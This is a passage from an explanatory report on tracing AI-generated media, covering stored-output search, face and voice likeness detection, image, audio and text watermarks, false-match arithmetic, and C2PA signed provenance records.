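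The researchers tried two kinds of search. One used a neural encoder to compare meanings. The other used BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They generated answers of 300 tokens, rewrote each one once with a paraphrasing model, and set every detector to flag 1% of human-written answers. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, with 3,000 stored answers:

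| Detection method | Original answers detected | Heavily paraphrased answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's classifier at the time | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Stored answers, compared by meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Stored answers, compared by shared words | 100% | 97.8% |

Comparing words worked better than comparing meanings, even though a paraphrase is supposed to change the words. People who answer the same question tend to say similar things, so a human answer can be close in meaning to a stored one without being copied from it. When the researchers pooled 9,000 answers that three models gave to the same questions, detection by meaning fell to 75.4%, while detection by shared words fell only to 95.2%.

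Passage length mattered more than the choice of model. The word search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases with only 20 tokens, and did much better from about 50. Database size had a smaller effect. As the database grew from one million to 15 million passages, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for encyclopedia articles. Even the largest database was small compared with ChatGPT's traffic at the time, which the researchers put at about two billion visits a month.

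However, according to the survey, later work found that paraphrasing a text five times in a row can cut the accuracy of this kind of detection by 75%. Anyone with a chatbot can now get five rewrites in a minute or two. The 97.8% figure is therefore best read as the result for someone who tries only once, and it comes from models that are several generations old.

Stored output may also contain text that someone other than the chatbot wrote, a problem that better searching can't fix. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, the provider stores a response that consists almost entirely of the student's own words, and the student's first draft will match it. Similarly, if a chatbot recites the Gettysburg Address, the stored copy will match anyone's quotation of the speech. Krishna and colleagues suggested searching the model's training data as well, to catch recited passages.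 To handle the student's essay, the provider would need to store the prompt with the response and check which of the two the words came from.

### Generators that keep a record

OpenAI is the best-known company to have traced its output this way. When it released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it had built an internal search tool that used "technical attributes of generations" to help verify whether a video came from Sora (*Sora is here*). By the launch of Sora 2 the following September, it was running internal searches for both images and audio (*Launching Sora responsibly*, 2025). OpenAI says these can trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) gives no error rates, and outsiders can't measure them because the tools are internal.

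OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026. Copies of its videos are presumably still circulating, and this method can trace them only as long as OpenAI keeps the index and has someone to run it.

The music generator Udio has an outside company keep this record. In April 2025 Audible Magic (2025) announced that it would fingerprint Udio's tracks when they are generated and put them into a database. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management* reports that streaming services and distributors can use the database to identify the tracks and apply the appropriate licensing rules. This arrangement is sensible because many of those businesses already use Audible Magic to look for copyrighted songs, so checking another set of reference files takes them little extra work.

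Suno, Udio's larger rival, also has a partnership with Audible Magic, but for screening uploads instead of registering output. Suno users can upload audio as the starting point for a new song, and Audible Magic checks it for copyrighted recordings. A buyer who hears that a generator "works with Audible Magic" should ask whether it registers its output or only screens uploads.

### Searching for a face

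YouTube's likeness detection keeps a record of people instead of files. A creator submits a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube computes a template of their face. It then searches each new upload for that face, much as Content ID searches for a song, and lists possible matches for the creator to review. The creator can ask for removal, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or leave the video alone.

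YouTube has expanded its likeness detection tool quickly. The tool opened to all creators aged 18 and over in May 2026, though not in every country, and since August a match can lead to a "likeness claim" that blocks a video completely (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In September YouTube added voice to the tool to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December it began offering artists a search for AI imitations of their singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). TikTok introduced a similar tool for politicians and government officials in November (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*).

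Likeness detection has a large advantage over a record of outputs because it doesn't depend on who made the fake. A video from a model running on a home computer shows the same face as one from Sora. As with Content ID, there is also somebody with a complaint who can decide what should happen.

A face match is weak evidence that AI was involved. YouTube warns creators that the list of matches may include real footage of them, such as clips from their own videos that other channels have reposted. The tool scans each video only once, at upload. A teacher who enrols after a fake has spread through the school therefore won't find the existing copies with it and has to report them by hand, whereas a record label that registers an old song with Content ID can find copies uploaded earlier.

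### One search, 180 billion comparisons

A search through a database is really a very large number of comparisons, each with its own small chance of a mistake. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f*, and the database has *N* entries unrelated to the suspect file, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is close to *N* × *f* when the result is small. This assumes that the comparisons are independent.

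Google has watermarked 180 billion images and videos, which gives an idea of how large a full record might be, though Google has not said that it stores a fingerprint of each. To keep the chance of any false match in a search of that many items down to 1%, *f* would have to be about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 18 trillion. An error rate of one in a billion comparisons would produce about 180 false matches in every search.

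Even with a false match rate of 1% per search, a platform that checked a million unrelated files a day would get about 10,000 false matches. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that a phone app for naming songs can return its closest match when the result is uncertain, because each clip can be assumed to be a known song. A copyright filter can't do this, because most uploads match nothing and a wrong match may block somebody's video. Searches for AI output have the same problem.

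The 64-bit image hash shows how little room this leaves. If every bit behaved like a separate coin toss, these would be the results for a picture that isn't in the database:

| Differing bits allowed | Chance of a false match per comparison | Expected false matches per search of 180 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.007 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.08 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,800 |

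So the search could allow at most four differing bits, and an ordinary crop would often change more than that. If a longer hash had 256 bits, each independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the search could allow about 69 to differ and still stay under the 1% limit.

The bits in a real hash are correlated, though. Landscapes are usually bright at the top, portraits have a face near the middle, and neighboring parts of a picture tend to be similarly bright, so knowing some bits helps to predict others. In an extreme case, a 256-bit hash might contain only 64 independent bits, each written four times. Two unrelated pictures would still differ by 128 bits on average, so a quick test would find nothing wrong. But they would come within 69 bits of each other about once in 8,800 comparisons, and a search of 180 billion entries would return some 20 million false matches. Correlation doesn't change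 the average distance, but it makes unusually small distances much more common, and those are the ones a search of a huge database returns as matches.

AI output may make this worse, because thousands of people type "astronaut riding a horse" into the same generator and get pictures with much the same composition. A developer therefore can't work out the error rate from the length of the hash and has to measure it on pictures that are unrelated but similar. The test has to be big, because a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ would produce only five or six false matches in 100 trillion comparisons, the number needed to compare ten million new pictures with ten million stored ones.

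Adobe searches in two stages. A fast search produces a shortlist, then a second neural network compares the suspect image with each candidate more carefully. Collomosse and Parsons found this second check "essential" for excluding false positives at scale. If the shortlist had 100 entries, the second network could wrongly match one candidate in 10,000 and still meet the 1% target. But the candidates are the hardest images in the database to rule out, because they were chosen for their resemblance to the suspect image, so an error rate measured on random pairs would be much too low.

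The person searching can also limit the search to part of the database. A teacher who knows that students wrote their essays in the first two weeks of March can search only the entries from those two weeks. If that leaves a thousandth of the entries, each comparison can be a thousand times more likely to produce a false match without increasing the expected number of false matches overall.

### What the record costs and who holds it

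At 256 bits each, 180 billion fingerprints take up less than six terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Even the full text of responses takes up little space. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's responses came to about five terabytes a month. Searching the record takes more work than storing it, but search engines already handle collections of that size.

Privacy is the larger problem. A record of everything customers generated will include medical questions, love letters and draft resignations, and fingerprinting does not fully conceal them. An employer who has an employee's letter can submit it and learn whether a chatbot wrote it, without seeing the database. Krishna and colleagues proposed limiting searches to trusted users such as teachers, returning only a yes or no, and capping the number of queries. They also argued that detection was a good enough reason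 to temporarily override a customer's right under European privacy law to have data deleted. That is their own reading of the law, and a provider should get legal advice before relying on it. Deletion requests do make detection harder, since a customer who plans to deceive somebody has the most reason to make one.

The people who search give up some privacy too. If a web browser looked up every picture that arrived without metadata, the database's operator would learn a lot about what the browser's users were reading. The browser would also have to look up ordinary photographs, because nothing in a file shows whether anyone has stored its fingerprint. Collomosse and Parsons therefore recommend adding a watermark to indicate when a search is worthwhile.

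However much a company spends, its record can't cover models that people run on their own machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight image model can generate pictures without any company seeing them. Each record also covers only one company's output unless companies pool theirs, so a newspaper with a suspicious picture might have to ask OpenAI, Google, Adobe and a dozen others, some of which offer no search.

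A shared standard could reduce the dependence on any one company. The International Standard Content Code is a fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text, image, audio or video file with free software. DW Innovation's *Why Content Needs a Fingerprint, Not Just a Watermark* describes CommonsDB, a public registry that held more than 1.75 million entries using the code by May 2026. The entries are declarations about public-domain and openly licensed works. CommonsDB shows that institutions can share a registry, but Google's output would need one about 100,000 times as large. A related scheme for declaring AI involvement is still a proof of concept. An open registry also has to deal with people who register files that aren't theirs, much as Content ID has to deal with bad reference files.

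### Fingerprinting again after release

Despite these drawbacks, a company that stores its output can improve its tracing method after the files have gone out. Suppose a generator releases a picture in 2026, and in 2027 people start using an editing trick that defeats the current fingerprint. The company can train a better fingerprint and compute it for every stored picture and for each suspect file it checks from then on. Copies edited before the new fingerprint existed then become traceable, provided that the new method can cope with the edit. The company can't improve a watermark this way, because it can't update the watermark in pictures it has already released.

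The company can compute new fingerprints only if it has kept the pictures, because the old fingerprints discarded most of the information. A record label doesn't have this problem, since it still owns the recording and can deliver it again. At one megabyte per file, 180 billion pictures would take up 180 petabytes, about 30,000 times as much space as their fingerprints, and video would need far more. Reduced copies of 20 kilobytes each would take up 3.6 petabytes, which is manageable for a large company, but a future fingerprint could then use only the detail that survived the reduction.

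Keeping the images also makes the privacy problem worse, since a leak would expose the images themselves. A provider has to decide at the start whether to keep them, because if it deletes its outputs after 30 days, it can apply a better fingerprint only to images from the last 30 days.

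## Putting a detectable signal into images, audio and text

A watermark detector can check a file without a stored copy of it. It uses either a secret key or a neural network trained alongside the one that added the mark to test for a pattern that would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The company running the generator has to hide this pattern where people won't notice it and most edits won't destroy it. Images and audio have plenty of room for this, because small changes to pixels or sound samples are hard to notice. Text has much less, because changing one word can change what a sentence means.

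### Marking a finished picture

Google adds its image watermark after the picture is complete. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks: an encoder that makes faint changes to a picture, and a decoder that scores a picture for those changes. Engineers train them together. The encoder marks a picture, software applies a random edit such as a crop or compression, and the decoder scores the result. It also scores edited pictures that have no mark. Training then adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

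loss(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + loss(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* the random edit. The loss penalizes wrong answers, and *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. The networks learn their own pattern, which survives the edits used in training and stays within the visibility limit *ε*. Raising *ε* makes the mark easier to detect but also easier for people to see.

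No formula measures well how visible a mark is, so Google relied on people. Team members compared the original and the marked copy side by side, and the mark was acceptable if they picked out the marked copy between 40% and 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. Outside raters saw one picture at a time and looked for flaws. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs were difficult to mark invisibly, partly because a faint pattern shows up on flat areas. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some pictures unmarked can improve the trade-off for the rest, although a detector will then find nothing in those pictures.

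Marking finished pictures lets a company with many generators use one encoder and one decoder for all of them, including future ones. However, the mark always alters the picture slightly, and adding it takes extra time.

### Marking a picture as it forms

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator in this research, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The operator can hide a pattern in the starting noise. To check a picture later, software runs the process backwards (called inversion) and looks for the pattern in the noise it recovers. The software usually doesn't have the prompt, so it can only estimate the starting noise.

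Tree-Ring, an early method of this kind, applies a Fourier transform to the starting noise, which rewrites it as a sum of waves, and places a pattern of concentric rings there. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring turned about its centre looks the same. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, give the test as an average distance,

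*d* = (1/|*M*|) Σ |*Wᵢ* − *F*(*z*)ᵢ|,

where *W* is the ring pattern, *F*(*z*) is the Fourier transform of the recovered noise, and the sum covers the set *M* of positions that the pattern occupies. A small distance counts as a match. The result is only a yes or a no.

Gaussian Shading hides a message in the noise instead. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, starts from 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The software makes 64 copies of each bit in a 256-bit message and scrambles them with a key so that zeros and ones are equally common. Each scrambled bit determines whether one number comes from the lower or the upper half of the bell curve. Both halves are equally likely, so the numbers still follow the same curve as ordinary noise, and the picture should look no worse. The detector recovers the noise, unscrambles the bits and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies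 of each.

The vote can correct many errors. *WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 64-bit message with 31 copies of each bit. If the detector read each copy correctly only 70% of the time, and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time for each bit. But one edit can damage many copies at once, so WaveMark spreads the copies across different positions and scales.

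A third place for the mark is the generator's last stage. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which an image decoder turns into pixels at the end. Stable Signature, published in 2023, retrains that decoder so that every picture it produces carries the same string of bits (48 in the original version). A separate network extracts the bits, and a statistical test checks whether enough of them match the expected string. Marking takes no extra time, and a developer can distribute the model with the mark built in. But anyone who downloads the model can replace the marked decoder with an unmarked one.

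If platforms scan uploads, the computation needed to check for a mark matters more than the computation needed to add one. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run orders of magnitude more often than marking. Cao and colleagues used 50 steps to generate each picture and another 50 to invert it, so checking a picture took roughly as much work as making one. A mark in the starting noise also depends on the model, so a company with ten models might need ten inversions for each suspect file. These are good reasons for Google to use SynthID's approach at its scale, but a small company with one model might reasonably choose differently.

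### Finding the marked seconds in a recording

SynthID marks audio by converting the sound wave into a spectrogram (a chart of frequencies over time), adding the mark there, and converting the result back into sound. Shazam's fingerprint also starts from a spectrogram. Google has published far less about how the audio mark works than about the image mark. OpenAI has applied SynthID to supported audio since 31 July 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

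AudioSeal, which Meta researchers released in 2024, is better documented. One network adds a very quiet sound, the mark, to the recording, and is trained to avoid sound that a listener would be likely to hear. A second network estimates the probability that the mark is present in each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. To train it, the researchers replaced random stretches of marked recordings with silence, the unmarked original or other recordings, and had it identify which samples still carried the mark.

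This helps when somebody edits a few synthetic words into a genuine recording. Suppose a one-minute interview contains four seconds of cloned speech. A detector that averaged its score over the whole minute might report nothing, because only 7% of the recording carries a mark. AudioSeal can flag those four seconds, so a journalist knows which sentence to ask about. The other 56 seconds could still be synthetic speech from a generator that doesn't mark its output.

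### Text: counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing those probabilities slightly according to a secret key:

1. Combine the key with the preceding token, or the preceding few, to produce a number.
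2. Use that number to choose a random share *γ* of the vocabulary as the "green list" for this position.
3. Add a fixed amount *δ* to the model's score for every green token.
4. Draw the next token as usual, and repeat with a new green list.

Suppose a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of coming next. If only "overcast" is green and *δ* is 2, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%. At another position, "grey" may be green instead. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but a detector with the key can rebuild the green list for each position and count the green tokens.

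In a text of *T* tokens without the mark, about *γT* should be green by chance. If the detector counts *g* of them, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

the excess over the expected count, measured in standard deviations. With *γ* = 0.5 and 200 tokens, chance gives 100 green tokens and a standard deviation of about 7.07. A count of 130 therefore gives a *z* of 4.24. The table shows what happens to this text after three kinds of change, using average counts.

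| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | Chance of scoring this high without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| One half replaced as a block | 200 | 115 | 2.12 | 1 in 59 |
| Every other token, on average, replaced at random | 200 | 107.5 | 1.06 | 1 in 7 |
| Only a quarter of the text kept | 50 | 32.5 | 2.12 | 1 in 59 |

If someone rewrites half the text as a block, the 100 surviving tokens include 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens include 50 by chance. The total of 115 is too low even for a lenient threshold that allows 1% false positives, which requires a *z* of about 2.33.

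Scattered changes do more damage because each green list depends on the token before it. If the replacements are random, only a quarter of the positions still have both their original token and their original predecessor. A longer context would leave even fewer positions intact, only about 3% with a context of four tokens.

The formula assumes that each token in an unmarked text has the same chance *γ* of being green, independently of the others. Repetition violates this assumption because a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. Detectors therefore normally count each combination of context and token only once. The detector also has to split the text into tokens the same way the generator did. For short passages, the exact binomial probability is safer than the bell-curve approximation used with *z*.

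A false positive rate that is correct on average across keys can still mislead, because the provider picks one key and keeps using it. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider with an unlucky key has a rate of 10%. They also tested a SynthID text detector of the kind Google probably uses, which sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text. On Python code, every key's false positive rate exceeded the advertised 1%. A small *z*-based probability is therefore reliable only to the extent that the submitted text fits the test's assumptions.

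Green lists also work on pictures from generators that produce image tokens in sequence. The detector first has to convert the finished picture back into tokens, and some of these differ from the ones the generator produced. According to Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, several such schemes involve retraining the network that does the conversion so that it recovers more of the original tokens.

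### Text: replacing the dice

Green lists make some words more likely than they were under the model's own probabilities. The schemes that large companies now use mostly avoid this by keeping those probabilities and replacing only the random draw that selects each word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as they would be with dice, but someone who knows the digits can check whether the players used them.

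SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each word through a tournament. The software draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. For each round, it uses the key and the preceding words to assign every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs. A word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and ties are broken at random.

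Suppose the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "overcast" and "windy", and the first-round values are 1 for "grey", 0 for "overcast" and 1 for "windy". "Grey" and "windy" each beat an "overcast". In the second round, new values give "grey" a 1 and "windy" a 0, so the model writes "grey". A detector with the key can recompute the two values for "grey", both of which are 1. About half the values in unmarked text are 1s. The share is higher in marked text because when two different words are paired, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. It has a 0 only if both words do.

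Google's published version used 30 rounds. Actually running them would take about a billion candidates for each word, so the software calculates the outcome directly from the probabilities. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps its original probability, because no word is more likely than another to get a 1. Google also compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that the test covered nearly 20 million responses.

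The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a related method in 2022. The software uses the key and context to give each candidate word a number *R* between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that word. If "overcast" has *p* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8, it scores 0.64. If "grey" has *p* = 0.3 and *R* = 0.9, it scores 0.70 and is chosen. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for the words in the text. An unmarked word contributes 1 on average, while "grey" contributes 2.3.

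With a fixed key, Aaronson's method always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so pressing "regenerate" would change nothing. To avoid this, OpenAI's textGrain uses the key to determine only a set fraction of each choice, and fresh randomness for the rest. This restores variety but weakens the signal. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses this loss. Meta's *TextSeal* (2026) switches at random between two keys, and can also locate a marked passage inside a longer document, much as AudioSeal does in a recording.

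How a company runs its model affects the mark too. To save time, many use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacements may lose the mark or carry it under a different key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, measured the effect on 200-token answers from an open model, with a false positive rate of 0.1%:

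| Scheme | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

These results come from Meta's researchers, who designed the last two schemes and had to choose how to combine the others with speculative decoding. When textGrain was combined with speculative decoding using OpenAI's own method, it reached 84%, but the model produced about 5% fewer tokens in each round. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports that its scheme detects 91% to 95% of 256-token responses and beats SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried. Since every company's comparison puts its own scheme at or near the top, buyers should ask for results on their own kind of text, from the model as their customers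 will use it.

### Why some text has nowhere to put a mark

Aaronson points out in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that nearly every response is one of an exponentially large number of about equally good ones, which leaves plenty of room for a pattern. A 600-word essay leaves much more room than a multiplication table, which has few equally good versions.

Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9% and the word is not on the green list, a *δ* of 2 raises the combined probability of all the other words from 0.1% to at most 0.7%, so the model still almost always writes "Mathematica". In SynthID's tournament, nearly all the candidates are "Mathematica", and when a word is matched against itself, the winner has a 1 only half the time, as in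 unmarked text.

Entropy measures how much choice the model has over the next word. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, while a 98%/2% choice has about 0.14 bits, so a text needs about seven such choices to offer as much room for a signal as one even choice. Sander and colleagues show that no scheme that preserves the model's probabilities can get more evidence from a token than the entropy it uses up on that token. Better engineering can only approach that limit.

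Computer code leaves a model few free choices apart from comments and names. Proofreading leaves even fewer, because a model that corrects the commas in somebody's essay returns almost entirely that person's words. A watermark detector will therefore probably not flag a student who wrote the essay and had a model proofread it, even though the essay would match a database of stored responses. In a translation, however, the model chooses every word, and Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original.

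Longer text makes the watermark easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. If 65% of tokens are green, *z* equals 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text. According to OpenAI's own results, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

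### How much a mark can say

The simplest mark indicates only whether a particular system produced the file. A mark can also carry a message, called a payload, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages. AudioSeal's 16 bits are enough for 65,536 messages, which could identify model versions or business customers. Giving each of a billion users a unique number would take 30 bits, and numbering each of Google's 180 billion marked images and videos would take 38 bits.

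A longer message leaves less room for repetition. WaveMark has 1,984 places in the noise that can each hold a bit. That is enough for 124 copies of a 16-bit message, 31 copies of a 64-bit message, or seven copies of a 256-bit message with some places left over. The seven-copy version would fail under much lighter editing. Making each copy stronger could compensate, but at some point it would degrade the picture. Capacity, quality and robustness trade off against each other, so a sales claim about one of them means little without figures for the other two.

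Text can carry so little hidden data that even a short message is difficult to embed. Suppose a provider wanted to hide a ten-bit customer number in the 200-token passage from the earlier example. It could use 20 tokens for each bit and let the bit decide which half of the vocabulary was green. If 65% of the tokens were still green, the detector would misread each bit about 9% of the time and get the whole number right only about 40% of the time. Researchers are working on better schemes, such as *PURA* (2026), but Anthropic says that Claude's mark carries no information about the user, organisation or chat. OpenAI's text detector likewise reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark.

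Attributing a picture to a particular user is also riskier than attributing it to a system because, as in a search of a large database, each extra comparison adds a chance of a false match. Cao and colleagues accept a picture as a user's if at least 46 of the 64 bits agree with that user's message. An unmarked picture has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of passing this test for any one user. If a provider compared the picture with the messages of a million users, it would expect about 309 false matches. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, it would have to require 54 matching bits, and would then miss more of the marked pictures that people had edited.

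Even a mark that is read perfectly identifies only an account. Someone other than the account holder may have used it, and the person who generated a picture didn't necessarily post it. To trace users, a provider also has to keep a table that links messages to customers, which brings back some of the privacy problems of storing output. For most labels, the name of the system is enough. Identifying a user makes more sense in a fraud investigation, where other evidence can confirm or contradict the mark.

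### Who marks text in 2026

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but had not released it, partly because it feared it would stigmatise people who write in a second language. A year later, all three companies mark at least some of their text, mainly because of the EU's AI Act.

| Company | Text that carries the mark | Who can check it |
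|---|---|---|
| Google | Output of Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | The public SynthID portal takes images, video and audio |
| Anthropic | Output of Claude models released after 2 August 2026, worldwide, with no way to switch it off; older models to follow | Anthropic has promised a detection service for outside developers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible users in the EU, and output for developers anywhere who switch it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

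OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies "with significant limitations". Changing a quarter of the words reduced OpenAI's detection rate to 17%. Much of that fall may be because the mark at each position depends on several preceding words. If it depended on the four preceding tokens, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens would leave only 24% of the positions intact. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but that a full rewrite will, and that a match doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

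Hardly anyone outside the companies can test these statements. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) pointed out in late November that most people still could not check a text for Claude's mark. OpenAI says it restricts its text detector because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. That is a sensible reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed and which requires a free public detector.

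### One key instead of a database

Watermarks avoid most of the storage and privacy problems that *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) associates with stored records of output. They also make false matches easier to control. A detector with one key runs one test per file, so it can keep false matches to 1% with an error rate of 1% per test. A search of 180 billion fingerprints would need an error rate of one in 18 trillion per comparison to do the same. The advantage shrinks as keys are added, because a detector that tries 100 keys has 100 chances of a false match.

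The key has to stay secret, though. Anyone who has the key to a text watermark can see which words carry the signal and change them, or write new text that passes the test. An attacker who has access only to the detector can still edit a file and resubmit it until the match disappears. Providers therefore limit who may use their detectors or how often, which makes the detectors less useful to the newspapers and platforms that need them.

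TextSeal2, by Sander and colleagues, offers a partial solution by combining two keys, one of which the provider can publish while keeping the other private. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, and the provider can use the private key to check for tampering. A provider could combine more keys and give a different one to each organisation that checks text, but the signal detectable with each key would then be weaker. With nine keys, its correlation is a third of what it would be with a single key.

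If Google strengthens SynthID in 2027, it will also have to keep a detector for the 2024 mark, because it can't update the mark in pictures already released. A better detector can recover somewhat more from old marks. For example, Mistral's TextOrca found the mark in more TextSeal responses than Meta's own detector did, using the same text. But if an edit has destroyed the pattern in a copy, no later detector can find it there.

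A leaked key causes a similar problem. The provider can switch to a new key for future output, but it can't recall the billions of files already marked with the old one. It has to either ignore the old mark and lose track of those files, or keep accepting a mark that other people can now copy.

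## Attaching a signed record to the file

A signed provenance record holds more detail than a watermark, but it sits in the file's metadata, so anyone can remove it without changing how the picture looks.

### Building and checking a record

C2PA's specification calls a complete record a manifest. An image generator that follows the standard builds one in four steps:

1. It writes a series of statements about the file, such as which software made it, when, and whether AI was involved. One of them has to be a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited".
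2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file and adds this as another statement. Unlike a perceptual hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit changes. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the record.
3. It hashes each statement and puts the results into one list, so that nobody can later alter a statement unnoticed.
4. It signs the list with a private key and attaches a certificate, which links the key to a named company or product.

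A checker verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. It also checks who issued the certificate. C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to makers of cameras and software. The specification calls a record "valid" if its signature and statements are intact, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to an authority the checker accepts. Somebody could set up their own authority, name it after a famous newspaper and sign valid records, but an ordinary checker would not report those records as trusted.

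Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, lets software embed a record in plain text as a run of invisible characters, although the EU Code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata. If someone changes even one word, the text no longer matches the hash, so an embedded record is unlikely to replace a watermark for a chatbot's answers.

### What a valid signature proves

If a record is trusted and its hash matches, someone signed it with the certified key, and the parts of the file that the hash covers have not changed since. This doesn't show that the scene was real or that the record's statements are true. If a photographer stages a car accident, the record will still correctly identify the photo as a camera capture. C2PA (2025) states that its records carry no judgement about whether their contents are true, so the reader still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

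That decision should depend partly on where the signing took place. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, points out that a generator in a data centre signs on servers its customers can't alter. The owner of a PC has administrator rights and can modify a program so that it signs false statements with a genuine key. Young and colleagues therefore don't expect high-confidence results from ordinary offline cameras unless the hardware has a protected area for signing. Newer certificates include a security level, but someone who sees only a tick or an icon won't know what that level is.

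A file can also count as "unchanged" after some kinds of editing, because the standard lets a signer exclude parts of the file from the hash. This allows a photographer to remove a location later, for example. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which excludes GPS data from the hash. A checker that C2PA had certified displayed the false location and gave no warning. Under the specification, the signer doesn't vouch for a location that appears only in the file's ordinary metadata, even if the hash covers it, so a newspaper that relies on a location should check that it is among the signed statements.

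Golaszewski and colleagues could replace a record's trusted timestamp without the checkers detecting the change. They also describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State, which passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later although the file had not changed. A record without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. Certified checkers sometimes disagreed about the same file, and some accepted certificates that the issuer had revoked. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They consider the cryptography sound and attribute the faults to the rules for using it. Version 2.3 included some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones.

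### From the generator to the feed

Suppose an estate agent generates a picture of a furnished living room to advertise an empty flat. The generator attaches a record stating that AI created the picture, and the generator's operator signs the record.

The agent then opens the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, brightens it and adds a logo. The program checks the existing record and keeps it, along with the result of the check, as the "parent" of a new record. It lists the logo as a component, notes the edits, hashes the new version and signs the new record. The file now contains two records. Only the newer record's hash can match the file, but a reader can follow the history back to the generator.

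If the program doesn't support C2PA, it may drop the record or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches. A later program can start a new record, but the history will have a gap.

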